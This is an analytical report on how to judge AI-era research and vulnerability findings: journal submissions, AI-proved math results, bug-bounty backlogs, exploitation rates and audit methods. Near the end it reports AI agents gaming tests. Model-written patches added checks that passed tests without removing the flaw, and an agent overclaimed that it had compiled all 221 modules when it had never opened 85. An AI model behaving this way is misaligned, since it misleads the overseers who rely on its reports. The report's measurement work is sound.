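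Some earlier detectors wrongly flagged people writing in a second language. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem here, because nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT scored low wherever their authors worked.

The bigger limitation is that Pangram analyzes only the wording. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to write their analysis code, outline sections and find better phrasing, but their editorial scored 8.8%, in the lowest group. A paper based on two years of fieldwork could score above 70% if a chatbot wrote up the results. The table therefore compares manuscripts by who wrote the prose and gives little information about how much AI contributed to the research.

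### Why a rejected manuscript may still be right

Heavy AI use was more common among authors whose papers the journal tends to reject anyway. After adjusting for readability and date, papers with fully AI-written abstracts had a desk-rejection rate 27 percentage points higher than those with fully human-written ones. When the editors also adjusted for whether all the authors worked in countries where English isn't the main language, the difference fell to 19 points. Teams working entirely in those countries had a desk-rejection rate 32 points higher, regardless of AI use.

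When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps the authors who rely on AI were already writing weaker papers, or perhaps too few people had submitted both kinds of manuscript for the comparison to detect a real effect. Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of AI from differences among the people who adopt it. They add that the journal gets too many weak manuscripts either way, which is true, but the distinction matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI makes research worse.

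Incentives probably affect who submits. After a well-known list of journals became a basis for rankings, some business schools responded by publishing more in those journals. The study compared 48 of these schools with 48 similar schools that had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions rose more at the schools that had responded more, and the extra submissions showed signs of AI. The difference was smaller when the study excluded schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

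Even a perfect comparison would only measure editors' opinions. A deputy editor rejects a paper at the desk after judging, without rerunning the analysis, that it isn't worth reviewers' time, perhaps because the theory is thin or the topic doesn't suit the journal. The editor can therefore reject a correct but dull result and send a false one with an interesting theory to reviewers. The prose counted too, because harder-to-read abstracts had higher desk-rejection rates and the heavily AI-written ones were much harder to read.

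Other journals published a few of the rejected papers, including 1.9% of the heavily AI-written manuscripts and 0.8% of those with very low AI scores. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, a summary from the editor-in-chief's university, reports that manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published, but they were only the most numerous. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, none in a selective journal, and many of the other rejected manuscripts may still be under review.

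### Growth at other journals

Many publishers manage submissions with ScholarOne. Dahl, who runs it, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* that journals using it received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after 17% growth the year before.

The accepted share of submissions fell by nearly a fifth between 2022 and 2025. Decisions on submissions grew by 43% and desk rejections by 72%, while desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49. These figures imply that acceptances grew by only about 17%, so journals accepted the added submissions at roughly 40% of the 2022 rate. The added papers may have been worse, but a journal with limited space would also accept a smaller share when it received more submissions.

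Submissions grew fastest at the smallest journals, rising 81% at those with fewer than 15 in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 20% at those with more than 1,500. Dahl points out that low-effort AI papers aimed at journals with little capacity to screen them would produce this pattern, and so would legitimate growth in new fields. Part of the difference may also come from sorting journals by a single quarter. A journal that normally gets 20 submissions but got only ten that quarter counts as small, and its return to 20 counts as 100% growth.

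### Formulaic papers and placeholder results

Some of the clearest evidence of mass-produced research comes from papers that use NHANES, a large US health survey whose data anyone can download. In 2025, Tulsi Suchak and colleagues searched for NHANES papers that linked a single factor, such as a nutrient, to a single health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 between January and early October 2024. The timing suggests that AI played a part, though the papers don't establish that it did.

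Someone can produce another paper of this kind by swapping in a different factor or disease, and the analysis in each paper may be correctly performed. But at the usual 5% significance threshold, testing 1,000 factors with no real effect will produce about 50 apparent links. A referee who reads about one of those 50 doesn't see the 950 tests that showed no link. When Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for multiple testing to 28 of the published links with depression, only 13 remained significant.

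Other manuscripts contain results from experiments that may never have happened. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and more than a dozen preprints with placeholder results or blanks. Shah, a computer scientist who studies peer review, found them with an automated search and checked them by hand. One ICLR submission includes the sentence "All numerical results are hypothetical and must be replaced with actual experimental results." Another gives "predicted" values for a study with human participants. One preprint's abstract reports a 100% success rate from a table captioned "Planning scenario, not measured results".

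Some papers on the list have "TBD" where results should be, while one uses "placeholder" for uncertainties that earlier work had not reported. Shah cautions that the statements don't prove that anyone used AI or meant to deceive.

Twenty papers are about 0.05% of the 40,458 under review at ICLR, too few to affect an acceptance rate. But Shah could find them only because the authors had left the captions in. Without the caption, a referee who judges from the text has little chance of spotting the same invented numbers. If one such author in a hundred forgot to delete the caption, about 2,000 submissions, or 5%, would contain made-up results, but nobody knows the real proportion.

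### What the proof checker Lean verifies

In mathematics, a computer can do part of the referee's job. Lean is a programming language in which people can state a theorem and write out its full proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as stated in Lean is proved, however long or unreadable the proof is. Specificity is therefore about as close to 100% as any review process can get.

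On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new results from an internal model, many with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals zero) determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, still unproved at the time, says that the real part is always exactly 1/2. Until October, mathematicians had excluded only a sliver at each edge of the range, and these slivers narrow as the imaginary part grows. The new result excludes all real parts above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, so the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8).

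A reader can trust the result without following the 199-page paper. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. A mathematician can read those nine lines and have Lean's kernel check the proof, and someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the check.

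Establishing this discovery doesn't require a valid-finding rate. It would be just as certain if the model had failed at every other problem, because no number of attempts can produce a valid proof of a false theorem. Unreported failures do weaken the published results in the health papers, because enough tests will produce apparent links by chance.

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list ways to cheat, such as proving a theorem that merely resembles the intended one, redefining a term so that the claim becomes trivial, or adding the desired result as an axiom. They use the program Comparator, which accepts a proof only if its statement and definitions are identical to those in a trusted copy and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Someone still has to check that the trusted copy is right.

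It can be difficult to tell whether a formal statement matches the original problem, even when nobody is cheating. Problem 741 on Bloom's website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős asks about the "density" of certain sets without specifying which definition applies. An AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version was still open in September. For OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

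Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, either. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, and another AI system translated them into Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), some of the problems already had published solutions, and number 397 had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is easy to mistake a solved problem for an open one because Erdős's questions and their answers are scattered across many sources. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the Erdős problems website had not marked as solved.

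A result can be new and correct but unimportant. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques. They rate a few others much more highly, including the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Lean accepts correct proofs of both kinds, so it takes an expert to tell them apart.

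Lean can also miss valid findings. A model may produce a correct argument but fail to formalise it, often because the argument relies on standard results that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. A rejected or unfinished Lean proof is therefore weak evidence that the argument is wrong.

### Successes without a denominator

A theorem is true however many other attempts failed, but those failures matter when judging the model that proved it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean proofs and no unproven steps. In a post quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success. Willison's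 *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many. Ten successes would be a 50% success rate over 20 attempts but only 1% over 1,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". The research literature has the same problem. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 mentions of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. It lists 103 as open and 93 as partly resolved, which leaves up to 521, or 73%, fully resolved. That percentage is a poor measure of how often AI succeeds, because people seldom write a paper about a problem they made no progress on.

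Success shares are much lower when researchers report every problem they tried. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), George Tsoukalas, Swarat Chaudhuri and colleagues had an AI agent look for Lean proofs of 353 open Erdős problems and 492 conjectures about integer sequences. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that screened 700 Erdős problems with AI and had experts check the promising answers. It produced 13 correct ones, but eight of those were already in the literature. (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits the system, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, with four new solutions instead of five.)

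First Proof, at the other extreme, is a set of ten research questions whose authors had found proofs but not published them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports attempts at all ten, and expert reviewers later judged about half correct.

| System and problems | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, First Proof | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| OpenAI model, First Proof | 10 | about 5 | 50% |
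| OpenAI model, October 2026 release | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| Proof-search agent, integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hard Erdős problems | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| Proof-search agent, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | 5 | 0.7% |

Much of this range comes from the choice of problems. Aletheia's success rate was more than 80 times higher on questions known to have short proofs than on a long list of open ones. A laboratory could therefore maintain or raise its success rate while attempting more problems by choosing easier ones.

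The success rate also depends on how success is defined. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had given the model (TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026)). But Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Counting only results with complete Lean proofs gives about 4%. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, presumably on a different set of problems.

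Leaving out failures also makes discovery seem to take less computing time. OpenAI says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If the failed attempts took as long, the model spent about 32 hours per result, including failures.

Adamczewski and Bloom give the fullest account of costs. Bloom picked 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Five AI models each attempted every problem once, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, at $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Counting the failures, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000.

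They then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. It solved three more problems, bringing the total to five, but the total cost passed $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. It solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, and two others in only one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts on another 56 problems and solved none of them. A list of successful runs would have 14 entries, ten of them for the same two problems.

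The list of 68 is still useful because Bloom fixed it before anyone had solved any of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's public record, listed 17 of them as solved by 29 October, many through OpenAI's October release. Solving a quarter of such a list in about two months is strong evidence of real progress. But the 17 include solutions from anyone, by any method and after any number of attempts, so 25% isn't any single model's success rate.

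## What happens to findings after they are accepted

Someone has to fix each finding that reviewers accept, so the amount of repair work depends on the number of findings. As submissions grow, the repair team can fall further behind every month even if the valid-finding rate is accurate and stays constant.

### A backlog at an unchanged rate

Suppose a team can repair 100 accepted findings a month and receives 90. It may fall behind in a busy month, but it soon catches up. Now suppose submissions rise by 76%.

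| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions a month | 360 | 634 |
| Valid-finding rate | 25% | 25% |
| Accepted findings a month | 90 | 158 |
| Repairs a month | 90 | 100 |
| Growth in the backlog each month | 0 | 58 |
| Backlog after a year | 0 | 696 |

If the team works in order of arrival, a finding that comes in at the end of that year waits about seven months. A team that could repair 180 a month would have handled the same rise without a backlog. An overseer therefore needs to know both the number of accepted findings and the team's capacity, neither of which can be worked out from the rate.

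The workload grows in the same way. Pesoli and colleagues separate the time needed to check each candidate from the time needed to prepare a repair for each confirmed one. If checking takes one hour and a repair takes eight, the programme needs 1,080 hours a month before the rise and about 1,900 after it.

### HackerOne's repairs

HackerOne's own figures show a gap of this kind. Rice reports that submissions had risen by 76% from a year earlier, while programmes were fixing about 19% more vulnerabilities, and that the backlog had reached a record. Critical and high-severity findings made up 32% of validated findings, up from a historical 26–28%. The median time to fix a critical finding had dropped below 15 days over the past year.

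The valid-finding rate was 25% in both years, but the number of serious findings roughly doubled, from between 1,700 and 1,900 a month to about 3,750. If programmes had been fixing as many findings as they accepted in March 2025, a 19% increase in fixes would bring the total to about 7,900 a month. With 11,700 new findings a month, the backlog would still grow by about 3,800 a month.

That estimate may be too high, because repairs come weeks or months after the reports. If the surge began in February, as HackerOne's head of operations says, many of the findings repaired in March were reported before then, and repairs may have caught up somewhat since.

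Critical repairs got faster while the backlog grew, which is what would happen if a team fixed serious findings first. In the example above, about 51 of the 158 findings (32%) are serious. The team can fix all of those within the month and still have time for 49 of the other 107. The backlog then consists entirely of lesser flaws. These still matter because, according to Rice, AI-assisted researchers are combining lesser flaws into serious attacks.

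Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of Verizon's annual report on data breaches, reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. That figure isn't limited to critical findings in bounty programmes, so it doesn't contradict Rice's.

### Whether severity ratings confirm the trend

Severity ratings are judgments, as validity decisions are, and they can drift, so a growing share of serious findings isn't independent support for Rice's conclusion that the added reports are real. About 27 of every 100 valid findings used to be rated serious. If reviewers upgraded just five of the other 73, the share would reach 32% with no change in the valid-finding rate. Submitters have a reason to argue for upgrades, because bounties usually pay more for severe flaws. They can also combine three lesser flaws into one serious report, which raises the share too.

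Reviewers could also have raised the share by becoming stricter about minor findings. Rejecting 16 of the 73 would have been enough, but it would also have cut the valid-finding rate from 25% to 21%. A steady rate therefore counts against this explanation, unless submissions improved at the same time.

Severity ratings of AI-found flaws differ greatly between assessors. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports on an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The two percentages may cover different findings, because maintainers may not have rated every one. Even so, the 40-point gap between assessors is much larger than the rise of about five points in HackerOne's comparison. That comparison is more reliable than the gap suggests if the same kind of people applied the same standard in both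 years, but Rice doesn't say whether they did.

Vulnerabilities in general show the opposite trend. Most publicly disclosed flaws get an entry in a shared catalogue called CVE, and the share of entries rated critical has roughly halved as their number has grown, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). The number of serious flaws can still rise when their share falls. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) counts about 1,300 high- and critical-severity entries from notable organisations in June 2026, around 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

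I therefore consider HackerOne's severity figures weak evidence that more serious flaws are reaching defenders, because a small change in how people rate findings would produce the same 32%.

### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

Attackers' behaviour is a better test of a flaw's importance than a rating, because attackers don't choose targets to improve a platform's statistics. The share of flaws they exploit also appears steady. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the 48,150 that another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted for all of 2025. It adds that, according to VulnCheck, the exploited share has stayed at about 1.4%. If so, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too.

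VulnCheck's own half-year report, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), describes a decline instead. It divides the number of flaws newly listed as exploited by the number of CVE entries published in the same period. This ratio fell from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Compared with the previous six months, exploited flaws rose by 10%, to 495, while CVE entries rose by 45%, so the ratio was about 1.8% half a year earlier. The roughly 11,000 additional entries came with only 45 additional exploited flaws, a marginal rate of 0.4%.

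The figure of 1.4% is also hard to believe for November. It would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, including VulnCheck's, listed only 674 for the first eight months. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, new listings would have had to rise from 84 a month to about 290. It seems more likely that the November reports repeated the figure for the first half of the year.

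Zero Day Clock deliberately avoids dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number of CVE entries. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so entries can rise without more flaws being discovered. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some issuers have been clearing backlogs.

The ratio also isn't strictly a share, because many of the flaws that attackers start exploiting in a given year were published in earlier years. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, equal to 1.8% of that year's CVE entries. But CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers had exploited 422 of the flaws published in 2025, or about 1%. Both figures come from VulnCheck, and either could be reported as "the exploited share".

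### Why exploitation has grown more slowly than disclosure

Other organisations' counts also show exploitation rising more slowly than disclosure. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures that Cisco's security researchers drew from the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

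| Source of the exploited count | Period compared | Growth in exploited flaws | Growth in published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with previous half | 10% | 45% |
| CISA | Year on year | 37% | 105% |
| Google | Monthly average, January–August 2026 with 2025 | 67% | 80% |

I calculated the last row from Google's counts of exploited flaws and the CVE totals from Zero Day Clock and CVE.ICU. Google's count of exploited flaws grew nearly in proportion to disclosures, while the other two counts grew much more slowly. The lists have different criteria. For example, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 flaws against its decoy servers in the first half of the year, and only 12 of them were on CISA's list.

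Late recording could explain some of the difference. Suppose people publish 25,000 flaws every six months, and attackers exploit 1% of them in the same six months and another 1% in the next. The ratio of exploited to published flaws is a steady 2%. If publications double to 50,000 and stay there, attackers exploit 500 of the new flaws and 250 of the previous batch, so the ratio falls to 1.5% before returning to 2% six months later, even though the flaws are equally dangerous throughout. In this example, a ratio that stayed at 2% during the doubling would mean that attackers were exploiting the new flaws more often or sooner than the old ones.

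Garrity also mostly avoided this problem by counting only flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in the same period of 2025 and 196 in that of 2024. The number of CVE entries had grown by nearly half since the first half of 2025, so the count would have been about 290 if the added flaws had been as attractive to attackers as the earlier ones. Late recording can't explain much of that shortfall, because attackers had the same 31 days to exploit each flaw.

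But attackers may already have been working at capacity. If they can turn only about 200 new flaws into attacks in half a year, publishing more flaws won't change that number, however dangerous the added ones are. If disclosures doubled, the ratio would then fall unless attackers' capacity doubled too.

Some evidence suggests that attackers' capacity is growing. The median time between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers say attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and work out how to attack systems that haven't installed them. But an increase in new flaws can also lower the median, because it makes the average exploited flaw younger.

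There is little evidence on how often attackers exploit flaws found by AI. Garrity found confirmed exploitation of 14 out of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall ratio. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. VulnCheck later found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, whereas a rate of 1.4% would have meant about six. Many of the 442 are recent, so the number exploited may still rise.

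The evidence best supports the view that the share of flaws being exploited has fallen so far, and that the added flaws have drawn fewer early attacks than the older ones did. It can't show whether the added flaws are harmless or attackers haven't tried them yet.

### The fixes in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws shows a much larger gap between flaws found and flaws fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger, which had 5,276 entries as of 2 November, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings.

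| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

The 217 fixes are 4.3% of the 5,083 entries that maintainers had received. VulnCheck compares them with all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidate findings and calls the result "a staggering failure", which is unfair because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about.

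Anthropic's dashboard shows a higher number for the same date, with patches released for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. KIberblick compared the two sources and found that only 217 of the 629 were marked "fixed" in the ledger. The ledger's labels may lag behind because Anthropic waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. The same lag could explain why VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger in November than in September.

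Even by the dashboard's count, patches lag far behind reports. A snapshot quoted by Openwall (2026), which runs security mailing lists, shows 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled even though the patched share doubled. Maintainers released about 100 patches a month while Anthropic sent them about 650 reports.

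Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared on 11 November. Five days later, it changed its disclosure rules without mentioning VulnCheck. Garrity had complained in July that more than 150 findings were overdue. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some high- and critical-severity flaws it reported are still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. Anthropic is giving the maintainers responsible for them another 30 days. For reports it makes from 1 January 2027, it will cut the usual 90-day wait before publication to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others.

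Anthropic says that different people increasingly find the same bugs. This makes the backlog more worrying, because every month that a flaw waits for repair gives attackers a better chance of finding it.

### Unfixed findings and false ones

A real flaw may go unpatched for several ordinary reasons, but some critics doubt the findings because so few have been fixed. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" when almost none of the flaws had patches.

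Many of the reports are new. VulnCheck's counts imply that about half of the 5,276 entries were added to the ledger in the eight weeks before 2 November. Some repairs take a long time, for example when they require changing a technical standard that other software follows. Maintainers may also agree that a bug is real but decide not to fix it.

Confirmed findings also queue at Anthropic before they reach maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by 2 November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through that route. Some of the other 4,100 or so may be duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

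However, some unfixed findings are probably false. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, without the outside check, and warns that these may contain false positives. The high confirmation rate for findings the firms reviewed doesn't cover these reports. The 629 patches show that maintainers thought at least 12% of the reports were worth acting on, but provide almost no information about the other 88%.

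KIberblick, which runs a small AI scanning service, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. It credits this to checking every finding and sending proof with it. It reported an average of eight flaws per project, close to Anthropic's 7.5, so the number of reports per project doesn't obviously explain the difference in fix rates. But KIberblick may have chosen more responsive projects, and it is promoting its own service.

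A patch doesn't guarantee that users are safe. Anthropic notes that its count of patches doesn't show how many people have installed them. A patch can also fail to fix the flaw. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested patches that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. A patch passed only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the software behaved. Few passed. The models often protected only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult flaws aren't representative of a whole backlog, and newer models may do better. But a team that cleared its backlog with patches like these would report a sharp rise in repairs while many of the flaws remained.

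## Measurements that can tell discovery from noise

An overseer can measure most of what a valid-finding rate doesn't show. The methods below take far less work than the original review, though each can give a wrong answer that looks right.

### Judging a random sample again

The overseer draws one random sample from the accepted submissions and another from the rejected ones, and has experienced reviewers judge both again. The share of valid findings in the accepted sample estimates precision, and the share in the rejected sample shows how many real findings the first reviewers missed.

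Suppose a share q of all accepted submissions is truly valid. In random samples of n cases, the valid share varies around q with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), and about 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of q. Calling that margin m and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / m²

The product q(1 − q) is largest when q is one half, so one half is the safe assumption when q is unknown. For a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 384.2, which rounds up to 385. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The size of the queue hardly matters unless it is small. A programme with 300 rejections needs a sample of 169.

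In the invented two-year programme, where the valid-finding rate was 24.75% in both years, an audit of this size would give these results on average.

| Valid cases among 385 | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sample | 350 (91% ± 3) | 187 (48% ± 5) |
| Rejected sample | 13 (3.3% ± 1.8) | 15 (4.0% ± 2.0) |

The accepted samples expose the collapse in precision immediately, and even 50 cases from each year would have been enough. Together, the two samples also recover the quantities that the rate alone can't determine. If a is the valid share of the accepted sample and b that of the rejected sample, then

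base rate = r·a + (1 − r)·b

sensitivity = r·a / base rate

For year two this gives a base rate of 15% and a sensitivity of 80%, which are the true values.

The estimate of missed findings is much less precise. A share of 4.0% ± 2.0 among 13,244 rejections means about 270 to 790 missed findings, and a sensitivity between 73% and 89%. The overseer would need to sample about 12,000 rejections from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 3.3% to 4.0%, but year one had only 7,525 rejections. Sampling borderline rejections more heavily than obvious spam, and weighting the results to correct for this, gets more information from the same hours of review.

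Auditing more accepted cases can't make up for skipping the rejected ones. In the earlier example with perfect specificity, re-reviewing every accepted finding would have turned up no errors, but a sample of 385 rejections from each year would have contained about one real finding in the first year and about 127 in the second.

The second reviewers shouldn't see the first verdict or the submitter's name. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of similar HackerOne reports that had received different verdicts and found that submitters with higher reputations did better in borderline cases. A reviewer who sees the name may repeat the first reviewer's bias, and the overseer will read their agreement as confirmation.

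An overseer could use a language model to audit accepted findings, but would have to know the model's error rates and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction before relying on the result. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-5 recognised 91% of valid reports but only 28% of invalid ones. At those rates, it would pass about 90% of the findings accepted in year one and 82% of those accepted in year two, when the shares that are actually valid are 91% and 48%. The test covered only publicly disclosed reports, and newer models may do better.

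Rechecking 770 reports at an hour each takes 770 hours. That is a lot for a small project, but 770 is only 1.6% of the reports HackerOne received in March 2026. Conference papers take longer. Arbuzov and colleagues allow two hours for a proper review and estimate that NeurIPS 2026 needs 184,000 hours of reviewing. Three new reviews for each of 770 papers would add 4,620 hours, or 2.5% of that total. The results would also be less conclusive, because NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same papers. Rerunning the analyses from a smaller sample of papers would probably be a better use of the time.

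### Submissions with a known answer

Another way to measure reviewers' errors is to slip cases already known to be valid or invalid into the queue. The share of valid cases they accept estimates sensitivity, and the share of invalid cases they reject estimates specificity. The overseer has to trust that the cases were labeled correctly, but doesn't need to trust a second reviewer.

For years, airports have used threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The officers knew about the system, which added threats to 2.9% of bags and showed them at once whether a suspected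 item was a projection.

About 100 projections per officer were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them. A reliability of 0.9, which is more suitable when a bad score could affect someone's job, required at least 357. By the last half-year, the number needed for a reliability of 0.7 had risen to 189, because officers were catching so many projections that their scores bunched near the top. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images.

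Officers who caught more projections also did better in covert tests, where people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But they caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for projections, so the projections were easier to catch. Some projections look artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found such flaws in about one image in six. The resulting bias is small. They estimate that without the flaws, the miss rate at one airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

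Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, because officers also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. This problem would be worse in a bug bounty that seeded only valid reports, since a triager who accepted everything would get a perfect score.

Seeding works well for automated reviewers, whose time is plentiful. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that reviewed payment software containing four planted defects. The agent accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them and found only two of the defects. Without the planted defects, a reader would have had little reason to doubt the review.

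Testing volunteers with fake reports is harder to justify. Airport officers are paid and know that the system tests them, whereas a fake report takes an hour from an open-source maintainer who never agreed to the test. In 2021, the Linux kernel's maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent deliberately flawed patches to see whether reviewers would catch them. Maintainers have even less time to spare now. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) says that the project was getting more low-quality reports than its team could handle, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some maintainers asked the company to send even its real findings more slowly.

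A fair version of the test would ask maintainers' permission in advance, pay for their time, and reveal each seed before anyone starts on a patch. Small projects would still receive too few reports for it. If sensitivity is near 90%, measuring it within five points takes 139 valid seeds, and curl was getting about 36 reports a month in April. Good seeds are also scarce, because reviewers may recognise a published flaw, and holding back an unpublished one leaves users exposed. Platforms with paid triagers and thousands of old reports are much better suited to this test, and 139 valid and 139 invalid seeds would add only 0.6% to HackerOne's March volume.

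### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Ecologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many in the next catch are marked. The same method, capture–recapture, can estimate how many valid cases reviewers missed. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers have used it since 1992.

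Two reviewers go through the same submissions without consulting each other. One finds 60 valid cases, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found 20 of the first reviewer's 60, or a third. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding everything else, 50 cases are a third of the total, so the total is

60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The reviewers found 90 different cases between them, which leaves about 60 that neither found. Statisticians prefer Chapman's version of the estimate when the numbers are small. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives it as (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the overlap. Here the estimated total is 147, with a 95% range of roughly 109 to 186.

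The method requires a complete second review of whatever it covers, so it suits a random subset better than a whole queue. It also needs accurate lists. If ten cases on each list are false and none of them appears on both, the lists contain only 50 and 40 real cases, and the estimate should be 100 instead of 150.

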